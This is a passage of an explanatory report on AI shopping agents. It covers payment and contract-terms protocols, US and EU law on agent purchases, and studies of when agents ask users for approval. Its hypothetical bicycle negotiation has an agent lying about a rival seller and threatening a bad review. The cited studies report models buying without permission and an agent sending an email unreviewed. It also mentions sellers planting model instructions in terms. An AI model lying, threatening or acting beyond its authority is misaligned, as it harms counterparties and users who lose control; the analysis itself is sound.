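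Thirty days would be enough time to bargain over a bicycle, whereas AP2's sample mandates expire after an hour. The FIDO Alliance says the user's biometric check must come before an agent can complete a purchase, but with thirty days allowed, that check could happen up to a month before the payment. The Paypers reported that merchants in autonomous mode receive enough information to judge whether to ask for further confirmation.

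Agent payments are still little used. On Mastercard's third-quarter earnings call in 2026, chief executive Michael Miebach said they were in their "early days", with volumes growing weekly but not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Shopify's Shop Pay is one of the first large services to use Agent Pay.

Visa's Agentic Ready programme mainly tests whether agent payments work. More than 175 card issuers in 45 markets are trying out these payments with their own cards, and Visa opened the programme to merchants and payment firms in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance*. Participants test how to recognize a trusted agent and process its payment. In one live pilot, agents paid already approved invoices, so there was no price left to negotiate. What a shopping agent's user approves may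 therefore depend on the product that uses Visa's network. For instance, a Visa cardholder with ChatGPT Wallet approves each cart.

| Scheme | What the user approves | How | Who else can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | One cart from one merchant | A click on "Buy" | Merchant, payment provider, bank |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The merchant, items, total and card for one purchase | Face ID, fingerprint or a similar check | Merchant, card network, bank |
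| Verifiable Intent, immediate mode | The final cart and payment | A signature after a biometric check | Merchant, bank |
| Verifiable Intent, autonomous mode | Limits on amount, type of merchant, period and place | A signature after a biometric check, possibly weeks earlier | Merchant, which can ask for more confirmation, and bank |

### Approving a budget and approving terms

A user who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget. As PYMNTS points out, the agent can stay within it while choosing the airline, accepting a non-refundable fare, adding travel insurance and splitting the trip across several charges. The user may have wanted none of these.

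Suppose the airline sells a seat for $900 without refunds or $1,200 with a full refund. Either fits the budget. If the chance that the user will cancel is *q*, the refundable seat costs an average of

1,200 × (1 − *q*)

dollars. This is less than $900 when *q* is above 25%. A user whose plans are settled should probably take the cheaper fare, while one who is waiting to hear about a new job might pay for the refund. The $3,000 limit gives the agent no way to tell which of these users it is working for.

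Asking before each purchase helps if the fare's conditions appear on the screen. ChatGPT Wallet shows the items and the total, so the user would notice a non-refundable fare only if the item's description mentioned it. An ACP cart can link to the shop's terms, but the user has to open the link. In autonomous mode, none of the types of limit listed for Verifiable Intent covers refunds. AP2's first version had a field for refundability, but none of the current version's ten standard constraints covers it.

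### How the Legal Context Protocol records terms

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) deals directly with terms. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private system for settling disputes, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched it on 24 June 2026. The association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) names Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair among the founding contributors. The association would gain work if merchants named it in their terms, as a sample file in the draft specification does. However, the protocol lets the parties choose another service.

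Version 1.4 of the specification, a draft from before the launch, has a very small compulsory part. A seller must publish a file at a standard address on its website, and the file must contain a link to a downloadable document with the seller's terms. According to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, this link is "the entire normative requirement". Everything else is optional, and the draft arranges the options in four levels:

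1. The agent can find the terms. If it goes ahead with the purchase, this counts as consent.
2. The seller also publishes a hash of the terms, which proves exactly what they were.
3. The buyer's side signs an acceptance of those terms.
4. The seller adds links to services such as dispute resolution and returns.

At the second level, the agent downloads the terms, computes their hash and compares it with the one the seller has quoted for the deal. If the hashes match and the agent buys, the hash goes into the payment record and both sides keep a copy of the terms. If an airline later changed "non-refundable after 24 hours" to "non-refundable", its document would no longer match the recorded hash. The text cannot be recreated from the hash, so at least one party has to keep a copy.

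At the third level, a signature ties the buyer to the document at a specific time. The seller decides whether to require one, and the draft suggests reserving signatures for unusual or valuable deals. If an agent booked a holiday, the signed record could prove that the fare was non-refundable and that the agent accepted it. It would not prove that the user wanted such a fare, and it might strengthen the airline's case if the user complained. The Legal Context Protocol acknowledges in *Appendix E* that a signature alone does not settle whether the agent had authority to accept.

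### What makes the agent stop for a person

PYMNTS reports that LCP halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But the American Arbitration Association's own *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* calls it "not a checkpoint in the transaction" and says it does not slow or block deals.

The draft specification explains most of the conflict. The pause comes from a buyer policy, a set of rules that the buyer writes and the buyer's own software applies before the agent commits to a deal. Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* suggests asking a person about:

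- any commitment above a chosen amount
- terms under the law of a place the buyer has not dealt with before
- an unfamiliar body for settling disputes
- a first deal with any seller
- anything else the agent marks as unusual

This part of the draft is advisory, so a buyer can leave out any of these triggers or have no policy at all. The draft warns, however, that a buyer who signs without a policy has "handed the service unilateral control over what the buyer commits to". It also lets a supervisor agent with greater authority give the approval instead of a person.

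In *Appendix A* of the Legal Context Protocol, a company's purchasing agent may sign for up to $10,000 on its own. When a seller proposes a $25,000 annual commitment, a person must read and approve the terms before the agent can sign. Under the same limit, an agent could book the $3,000 holiday without asking anyone. That limit suits a company more than a family, but a lower one wouldn't necessarily help. With a limit of $2,000 per commitment, the agent could still book a $1,200 flight and a $1,500 hotel separately without asking. The user would need a limit on the total, or a rule that the agent ask before its first deal with any seller.

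Neither rule specifically covers refunds. The sample policy requires the seller to have a returns process, but the software only checks that the seller's file has a web address for returns. An airline whose returns page says "no refunds" could pass.

In the draft, the policy software checks only structured fields, such as the price and the jurisdiction, because a dishonest seller could plant instructions for a language model in the ordinary text of the terms. This makes the software harder to trick, but it also leaves most of the contract unchecked. A buyer could add a field for refundable fares if sellers published that information in a form the software could check. In the first-time-seller case, the person could at least read the fare's conditions before approving.

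The record also does not fully show which decisions the shopper approved and which the agent made alone, the point PYMNTS considers most important. In the $25,000 example, a person approves the deal and then the agent signs with its own key, as it does for smaller deals. The draft lists six items that the parties hold afterward, including the signed acceptance and the buyer's policy, but not the person's approval. A court could infer from the policy that somebody must have approved the deal, if the software worked and the policy had not changed. But the buyer keeps the policy, usually in private, so the seller could reasonably ask for more proof.

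Keeping the policy private does help a buyer who bargains, because the seller does not learn that the user would pay $400 for the bicycle. In AP2's first version, the seller could learn this from an intent mandate.

### Whether the record includes the negotiation

The required part of LCP and its first three levels cover the terms of the deal, not the messages that came before it. The *Specification Overview*, a draft from when the protocol was called Agent Legal Context, included negotiation in the protocol's scope.

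The fourth level can go further. Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* gives an invented example in which a hospital's agent buys an MRI scanner from a German manufacturer. The agent negotiates the price down from $189,500 to $185,000, and the head of purchasing signs the terms. An outside company then creates a record of the agreement that refers to all six negotiation exchanges, each with its own hash. When the manufacturer delivers a cheaper model, the exchanges help prove which scanner it had offered.

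LCP can be part of a system that records offers and statements as well as accepted terms, but only with an optional outside service. The draft's list of what the parties hold after a fourth-level deal does not include negotiation messages. The hospital's best evidence, the manufacturer's signed checkout, also comes from outside LCP. The draft calls it the most important document in the case, and AP2 already requires merchants to sign the checkout.

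A hash proves that nobody has altered a message, but not that the message is true. If the bicycle agent falsely claims to have another seller, the record will preserve the false claim. That record could still help the seller prove the lie later if the agent's own search history showed no such offer. A recorded threat would be stronger evidence, because the words themselves do the harm.

In the MRI example, the outside company creates the agreement record only after the transaction is complete. If a seller refuses to give in to a threat and the deal fails, there may be no record.

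The table applies these schemes to the bicycle. The last column assumes that the buyer has adopted all of LCP's suggested triggers and has not bought from this shop before.

| Act | ACP or ChatGPT Wallet | Verifiable Intent, autonomous mode | LCP with a buyer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about condition | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| 2 and 3. Offers of $320 and $360 | Does not stop them | Does not stop them | Unclear: the shop could accept, but the policy is written for the seller's proposals |
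| 4. False claim of another seller | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| 5. Threat of a damaging review | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it, unless the agent marks the deal as unusual |
| 6. Acceptance at $380 | Does not stop a message accepting the price | Does not stop a message accepting the price | Stops it, because the shop is new to the buyer |
| 7. Payment | Stops it | Allows it within the signed limits | Stops it if nobody has approved the deal |

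LCP's rule about new sellers is useful because it can involve the user before the agent accepts, even for a cheap purchase. The user could then read the terms and turn down the bicycle, but the shop would already have received the threat.

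## What contract, consumer and payment law requires

A signed mandate or a recorded hash can help prove what an agent agreed to, but the law decides whether the agreement binds the user. American law generally lets an agent buy without a person's approval and usually holds the user to the purchase. In the European Union, by contrast, a shop must have the customer acknowledge that an order costs money, and the customer's bank must usually have them approve the amount and the recipient. Neither American nor EU law requires anyone to approve the messages that lead to the deal.

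Most of these rules are older than AI agents. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a review by a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes, found no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK that was written for agents' purchases. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, though he warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

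### American contracts that nobody reviewed

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, and New York has a similar law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, as published by the West Virginia Legislature, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The act covers private sales as well as sales by shops, so it would apply to a person selling a used bicycle.

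Section 14 therefore answers the first question, because it allows a contract to exist without anyone's approval. But it says only that a contract "may" be formed, and leaves the rest to ordinary contract law. When no person looks at the deal, the act's official comments find the user's consent in the intention that "flows from the programing and use of the machine", which they treat as a tool. In one of their examples, a company's computer sends a purchase order when conditions set in advance are met.

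A conventional ordering program buys what its owner told it to buy, but a user who asks an AI agent for "a good used bicycle" leaves it to choose the bicycle, the price and what to say to the seller. Proskauer points out that the agent's developer and its user may also want different things. For instance, a developer could steer purchases to a shop it has a deal with. The commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) anticipated part of this problem, noting that if programs learned to act autonomously, courts might interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

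The federal E-SIGN Act allows contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't specify when an action is attributable.

### When the agent makes a mistake

The best-known protection in Section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, is for a person dealing with someone else's agent. Suppose the bicycle's owner, bargaining with the user's agent, types $34 instead of $340. The owner may cancel if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if the owner reports the mistake promptly, returns any money received and hasn't benefited from it. The parties can't waive this right by agreement.

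The comments recommend a confirmation screen as a way to meet the requirement. Section 10 thus gives a buyer's agent a legal reason to ask the seller to confirm the price, but no similar reason to ask its own user.

If the agent itself makes the error, the user must rely on a different part of the section. When both sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that side may cancel if the procedure would have caught the mistake. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which usually lets a party out of the contract if the other side had reason to know about the error and the mistaken party did not bear the risk of it.

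Suppose the agent means to offer $360 for the bicycle, which is advertised at $450, but offers $3,600 by mistake. The seller must realize that this is an error, so the user has a good chance of cancelling. If the agent offers $390 instead, the seller sees an ordinary offer, and the user will probably have to pay the extra $30.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

An AI agent's misunderstanding of the user's wishes is harder to classify than a wrong digit. Lawyers often turn to agency law, which covers people who act for others, such as a friend who buys a bicycle for the user.

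The friend has actual authority to do what the user has asked and what the friend reasonably believes the user wants. If the user sets a limit of $340, the friend has no actual authority to offer $360. That offer may still bind the user through apparent authority, if the user's own words or conduct gave the seller good reason to believe that the friend could make it. If the user told the seller "my friend will settle the price", that would probably be enough, but the friend's own assurance of having authority would not.

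If the agent lacked authority, the user can also ratify the deal afterwards under agency law, by agreeing to it or by riding away on the bicycle. This differs from a union vote to ratify a new contract, where both sides know from the start that the deal is provisional.

Applying these doctrines to software is disputed because software is not a legal person. It can't agree to act for someone, and a seller who might sue the friend for exceeding instructions can't sue the software. If an AI agent is only a tool, its $360 offer is the user's offer, and the $340 limit doesn't affect the seller. If agency law applies by analogy, the user can at least argue that the agent had no authority to offer $360.

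The two views will often give the same answer, because a seller who receives a message from the user's own account sees no limit on the agent's powers and has no reason to suspect one. The views could differ when the agent introduces itself as an AI with restricted powers, since the seller then has reason to ask what those powers are.

A written limit may not settle what the user authorized. An article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, describes a user who tells an agent to reorder the "usual" printer toner. The agent finds it out of stock, buys a substitute from an unfamiliar shop and pays extra for overnight delivery. The provider can show that the purchase fell below the spending limit and followed the substitution rule, but the user can still say that "usual" meant the usual brand from the usual shop.

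Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, make the same objection to the technical standards that identify and connect agents. These standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. They propose a registry of agents and legal documents that software can check, so they have an interest in finding the present system inadequate, but their distinction between technical and legal authority is sound.

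Courts have considered businesses' software more often than consumers' agents. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a fare. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so a business can be responsible for information its software gives before a sale. A court might be more lenient with a consumer, who didn't build the system and can't test it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, also from 2024, an American court let a claim proceed that the vendor of an AI hiring tool, rather than the tool itself, had acted as employers' agent.

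### Getting the money back in the United States

Even if the purchase contract binds the user, whether the bank will refund an unapproved payment depends on how the agent paid.

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official text and commentary, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, which leaves the consumer "fully liable". If an AI agent counts as such a person, a user whose agent has a $400 limit and pays $450 by debit card can't recover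 the extra $50 from the bank on this ground.

Sources disagree about how clearly existing law covers payments made by AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the matter largely settled, whether the consumer gave access to a human or an AI. But in January 2026, CBA, a US bankers' association, wrote that existing protections have "an uncertain application to agentic payments".

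Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and software is neither, which leaves some doubt about how the rule applies to an agent's payments. The user still seems likely to be liable, because either the user initiated the payment or the company running the agent did so with access the user had given it. The user has a stronger case if a criminal takes over the agent with planted instructions, because the CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorized when someone obtained the card or code by fraud. It is unclear whether hijacking an agent counts as obtaining the card or code.

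The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that the CFPB should update the rule because an agent might buy the wrong quantity or pay a mistaken price that a human would have noticed. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which uses a broader test. A charge is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014). The cardholder owes at most $50 for an unauthorized charge.

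A federal appeals court noted in a case on FindLaw that state law normally decides whether apparent authority exists. An employee had used her company's American Express card without actual or implied authority, but the court held that the company gave her apparent authority for later charges by repeatedly paying the bills. A user who keeps paying for an agent's unapproved purchases could face the same argument.

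Credit card users can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some people to use this right when they merely dislike what the agent chose. The merchant usually bears the loss. Wire transfers give the customer less protection. If the bank follows in good faith a reasonable security procedure that the customer has agreed to, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

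The user may also blame the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers this the main unsettled risk. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but allows one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. A court would have to decide whether the user's instructions included "a connection I can actually make". Proskauer expects courts to look first at the provider's terms of service, and early terms for such products disclaimed responsibility for what the product did.

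### Approving an order and a payment in the European Union

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 comes closest to a general approval requirement for online purchases. Just before a consumer places an order that costs money, the shop must clearly show the main features of the goods and the total price. The consumer must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay. If there is a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the shop breaks this rule, the consumer is not bound by the order.

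The directive is written as if the consumer places the order, and it doesn't mention software. If an agent's click counts as the consumer's acknowledgement, a correctly labelled button protects the shop even though no person has seen it. If only a person can acknowledge the obligation, a shop that sells to an agent may be unable to enforce the sale. This question doesn't arise when Chrome's auto browse leaves the last click to the user.

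Consumers also have 14 days after delivery to return most goods bought online, without giving a reason. This protects the user even when nobody approved the purchase, although the user often has to pay for the return. Both rules apply only to purchases from businesses, not to purchases from private individuals.

Payment law adds a check called strong customer authentication. The bank must verify the customer with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval must also apply only to a specific amount and payee, which the customer must be able to see. If the user approves €380 for a bicycle shop, the agent can't use that approval to pay €390 or to pay another shop.

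Banks may skip the check in some cases, including many payments of up to €30, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments to anyone the customer has listed as trusted. An agent could therefore pay a trusted shop without new approval from the user. When the check applies, refusing it stops the payment but doesn't cancel a contract the agent has already made.

The EU is replacing these payment rules. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which keeps strong customer authentication. The regulation comes with a transition period, so the older rules still governed payments at the end of 2026. The UK Treasury consulted on whether the rules on consent, customer checks and liability should change for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and Chargeflow found no Treasury response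 by mid-November.

### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed rules for software that makes contracts for consumers. Article 26 of the draft Digital Fairness Act would require the provider to ask each consumer, on first use, to choose one of three settings, as William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains. The consumer could choose to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none, and could change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to present key information, including the price and the merchant's name.

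The law would guarantee users a choice about approval but would not usually require the approval itself. The exception is when the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant. It must then say so and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has switched all confirmations off.

CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the law firm Bristows sees two open questions: whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment "for proposing" a contract, and whether a shop's own agent always has a conflict of interest. If such commissions count, an agent financed by them could never buy anything without asking the user.

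Article 26 deals with contracts, so it would not require the user to confirm the agent's questions, false claims or threats. It is less clear whether the user must confirm offers. An agent that has to obtain confirmation before making a contract should ask before it sends an offer that the seller can accept. That reading fits William Fry's summary, which refers to contracts the agent "proposes", but a provider might wait to ask until the seller has replied.

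The proposal is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council can still change it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. It leaves the validity of contracts to national law. The Commission has also proposed amending the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains the order-button rule, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

### Two sets of model rules

The UN's commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Like UETA, it has no force until a legislature enacts it, and it accepts contracts that no person has reviewed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who used the system to take them. A party can't escape responsibility just because the result was unexpected.

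An optional provision softens this by preventing the other side from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. For the bicycle, this gives much the same result as the law of mistake. The seller could not hold the user to $3,600. The provision would probably not protect the user from an offer of $360, because that price would not look surprising to the seller.

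The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, has written model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. They also attribute the assistant's actions to the consumer, but they would require assistants to be designed so that the consumer can stop a contract before it is concluded. A right to stop is weaker than an approval requirement, because the deal goes ahead if the user says nothing. It works only if the agent tells the user about the deal in time. An agent could tell the user about a $360 offer an hour before sending it, but in a live chat the seller might accept within seconds.

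### Terms that make the agent's choices the user's own

Shops and payment companies can set out in their terms who is responsible for an agent's purchases, without waiting for courts to decide. The American retailer Target's terms, for instance, treat purchases by an agent the customer has authorized as the customer's own. eBay's user agreement bans agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. This is one of the few rules anywhere that require a person to be involved in a purchase, although it protects eBay and its sellers more than the user.

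Visa's network rules contain similar terms. According to Chargeflow's account of the October 2026 edition, a company that provides payment agents must obtain the cardholder's consent and verify their identity before acting on payment instructions, and the agent may use only criteria the cardholder has set. Another clause makes the cardholder responsible for "any actions" the provider takes. Read alone, the clause would cover a purchase outside the cardholder's criteria. Chargeflow advises merchants to cite it when a customer says that the agent acted alone.

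Visa's rules mainly bind banks and other companies in its network, and a private contract can't remove rights that a statute guarantees. Goodwin notes that following network rules doesn't protect a provider from its own customers' claims. In *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, Earp-Thomas (2026) asks whether an agent's click on "I agree" binds a user to a shop's terms if the user has never visited the website. He recommends that merchants either have a human accept the terms or check that the user has expressly allowed the agent to accept them.

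### Is the agent's $360 offer binding?

Suppose the user told the agent to spend up to $400 on the bicycle. The agent offers $360 without asking, and the seller accepts. In the United States, the user is very likely bound by the deal. The offer was within the limit, section 14 of UETA does not require anyone to have reviewed it, and most states require a written contract only for goods costing $500 or more.

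Suppose the limit was $340. The user can argue that the agent exceeded its authority, but the seller received a normal offer from the user's account and knew nothing about the limit. A court would probably side with the seller, whether it regarded the agent as a tool or applied the doctrine of apparent authority. The user would have a stronger case if the seller had known about the limit, but would lose that case by accepting the bicycle anyway.

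If the user refuses to pay, a confirmation prompt at act 7 keeps the money in the account but does not undo the deal. An American seller can generally resell the bicycle and claim

agreed price − resale price + reasonable costs of the resale

If the next buyer pays $340, the user owes $20 plus those costs. Few sellers would sue over a bicycle, but a seller might sue over a $36,000 car that resells for $34,000.

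| Act | Must the user approve? | What follows if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about condition | No | Nothing, since a question proposes no terms |
| 2 and 3. Offers of $320 and $360 | No | The seller's yes probably binds the user |
| 4. False claim of another seller | No | The seller may be able to cancel or claim damages later |
| 5. Threat of a damaging review | No | The seller may have a remedy later |
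| 6. Acceptance at $380 | US: no. EU: a shop needs an acknowledgement of the duty to pay, possibly from the agent | Usually binds the user, who can return most goods bought from an EU shop |
| 7. Payment | US: no general rule. EU: usually yes, for that amount and payee | US: the bank will probably not refund a debit payment. EU: a payment that needs the check should not go through |

The agent can avoid most of the uncertainty about acts 2, 3 and 6 by writing "subject to my user's approval" in each offer and acceptance. The seller's agreement then doesn't complete the contract, and the user can still say no without owing anything. But the seller isn't committed either, and may sell the bicycle to someone else while the user decides.

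## Tests of when agents ask and how people approve

The law rarely requires users to approve what an agent does, so most approval depends on whether the agent asks and whether the user pays attention. In experiments published in 2026, language models asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging one, and people approved many actions they should have refused.

### Four possible responses and 48 matched pairs

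*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short invented scenarios. Each scenario contains a user's instruction, some context, and one action the agent might take. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

When an agent asks for permission, as in "May I permanently delete this file?", the user answers yes or no. When it asks for a fact, as in "Which of the two files called final_report.pdf do you mean?", the user has to supply information. In the bicycle example, "May I offer $360?" asks for permission and "Do you mind a scratched frame?" asks for a fact.

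Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ in only one feature, with twelve pairs for each of these:

- **Scope:** whether the user asked for this action or for something narrower, such as a list of calendar conflicts instead of a change to the calendar
- **Stakes:** how costly a mistake would be
- **Reversibility:** whether the user can undo the action, as with a file moved to the trash instead of permanently deleted
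- **Visibility:** whether other people will see the result

Three computer science students labelled every scenario. All three agreed on 79, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on seven. Pochampally therefore treats their labels as a reference point rather than as the correct answers.

Pochampally looked at the scenarios and then wrote a crude keyword rule to show how misleading agreement with such labels can be. Under the rule, an agent should ask for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases suggesting missing information. Otherwise, it should ask for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and act if none does. The rule matched the students' majority on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did.

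However, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models shifted in the expected direction in 22 to 34. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, at 73.4%, but raising the stakes did not change how often it acted in any of the twelve stakes pairs. A company that chose a model by its agreement score could end up with one that acts as often on a $38,000 car as on a $380 bicycle.

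Scope had the largest effect. When the user had not asked for the action, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. The students' votes for acting fell less, from 81% to 53%. Making the action irreversible reduced the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by up to 65. Visibility made little difference to any model. The estimates for individual features are rough, because each comes from only three families of scenarios, and 13 of the 24 stakes and reversibility pairs also changed something else.

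The visibility result is a concern for bargaining, since another person reads every message the agent sends. The scope result is more reassuring, because a user who asks for a bicycle has not asked for a lie about another seller, but it may not apply to lies that lower the price. The scope pairs contrast a requested action with a plainly different one, whereas such a lie is a way of doing what the user asked, so a model may not treat it as going beyond the request.

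### Judging an action and carrying it out

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats. Changing the format shifted how often Claude Opus 4.8 acted by at most 4.2 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, the largest shift was 52.5 points. In eight of the ten models, restating the options in the style of a policy caused the largest shift.

In another test, the models had to carry out the same 48 tasks with simulated tools. They had to choose their own actions instead of judging a proposed one, and they could always ask the user a question. The table shows how often they asked for permission when judging and how often they stopped to ask the user when acting.

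| Model | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Every model asked for permission less often when acting. The experiment can't show why, because the acting test hid the proposed action, changed the response format and never mentioned permission. These rates aren't comparable with Operator's 92% recall, since OpenAI had specifically trained Operator to ask. But an agent in real use has to choose its own actions, so the acting test is closer to what users will experience.

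When a model did ask, Pochampally replied with a fixed yes. This reply led the model to act after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but it worked for only 65% of questions that offered an alternative and a third of questions about timing. A yes would also not tell a model which option to choose if it asked, "Shall I offer $360 now or wait until tomorrow?"

The models did much better when a written policy determined the answer. Pochampally tested three of them, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask) ranged from 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions.

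### What this means for writing an approval rule

A rule should name the acts that require approval instead of describing their qualities. "Ask before sending any price to a seller" is easier to apply than "ask before high-stakes actions", which relies on the kind of model judgment that varied so much in DelegationBench. Google's Chrome rule on "submitting web forms" names an act, while OpenAI's cloud browser rule on commitments describes a quality.

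Pochampally's policies came with the facts needed to apply them, however, and a rule against false claims would not.

The results also suggest that developers should test a rule by giving an agent whole tasks and wording the same instruction in several ways. A test that shows the model an action and asks whether to proceed may make the agent look more cautious than it is.

Code should enforce approval rules where possible. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the software of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants, but did not run it. They concluded that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a written prompt enforces it.

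### Wanting a product and allowing its purchase

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) studied the difference between an agent finding something that suits the user and having permission to buy it. It used 270 invented purchases of clothing and hotel rooms, based partly on real customer reviews. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the most they would let an agent do: buy nothing, ask before buying, or buy automatically.

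The study began with a favourable case and changed one thing at a time. Apart from whether the product suited the shopper's taste, it varied four factors:

- whether the product information resolved the shopper's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough
- whether the shopper could return the item or cancel the booking
- how the price compared with the shopper's limit
- whether the offer seemed urgent, for instance because stock was low

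Even when the product was suitable, returnable and normally priced, participants withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of the 63 answers. In most of those 37, they wanted the agent to ask first. Participants allowed automatic purchases in 50% of hotel cases but only 25% of clothing cases. Agreement among participants was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

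Sixteen models then faced the same kinds of decisions. Without a personal policy, they often bought automatically when the participant had not allowed it, at rates from 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87% for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B. The instructions encouraged this by saying that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want interruptions unless truly necessary. Many users would give similar instructions, but the figures do not show how the models would act under neutral ones.

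The wording of the instructions again made a large difference. When product information was missing or contradictory, the models did not buy in nearly every case if told to buy only when certain, but in about 60% of cases if told simply to buy the best match. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or contradictory.

Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought in 91% to 99% of otherwise favourable cases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the shopper's limit. They almost never bought when the price was 20% above the limit. With a $400 limit for the bicycle, such an agent would probably refuse to pay $480 but be about as likely to buy at $360 as at $200. A user who wants to be asked before the agent pays $360 has to set a lower limit.

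Shimizu and colleagues tested two ways to restrain the models. In one, a separate, cheaper model checked whether the product information resolved the shopper's concern and, if it did not, replaced the purchase with a question to the shopper. This stopped every purchase made on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it led to 181 questions, while asking before every purchase would have led to 657. But the invented product descriptions made the evidence unusually clear, and the researchers did not try the check on real shops.

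The other method gave each model a short policy based on one participant's answers. Every model made fewer unauthorized purchases, but the rates still ranged from 11% to 48%. That looks worse than the near-perfect rule-following in DelegationBench. Part of the gap may exist because the policies only approximated what each participant wanted and the models still had instructions to complete the purchase. With the policies, the models also failed to make 36% of permitted purchases, up from 15%.

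A statistical model needed 30 to 40 of a person's answers to predict, with a median accuracy of 79%, whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. For the one participant who judged all 270 cases, answers about clothing did not predict answers about hotels, or vice versa. Knowing that a user lets an agent reorder socks may therefore be of little help in predicting whether the same user wants it to negotiate the price of a bicycle.

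Two of the fifteen participants were study authors, but excluding them did not change the main results. All fifteen judged an invented shopper's purchases, with none of their own money at stake.

### Regret after a sent email

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The researchers use "delegation regret" to mean a user's discomfort that the agent acted without authorization, even if it did so well.

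The clearest case was an email to a professor, which the agent wrote and sent without showing it to the student first. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first at 4.65 for this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation as a risk. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still expected a chance to review it.

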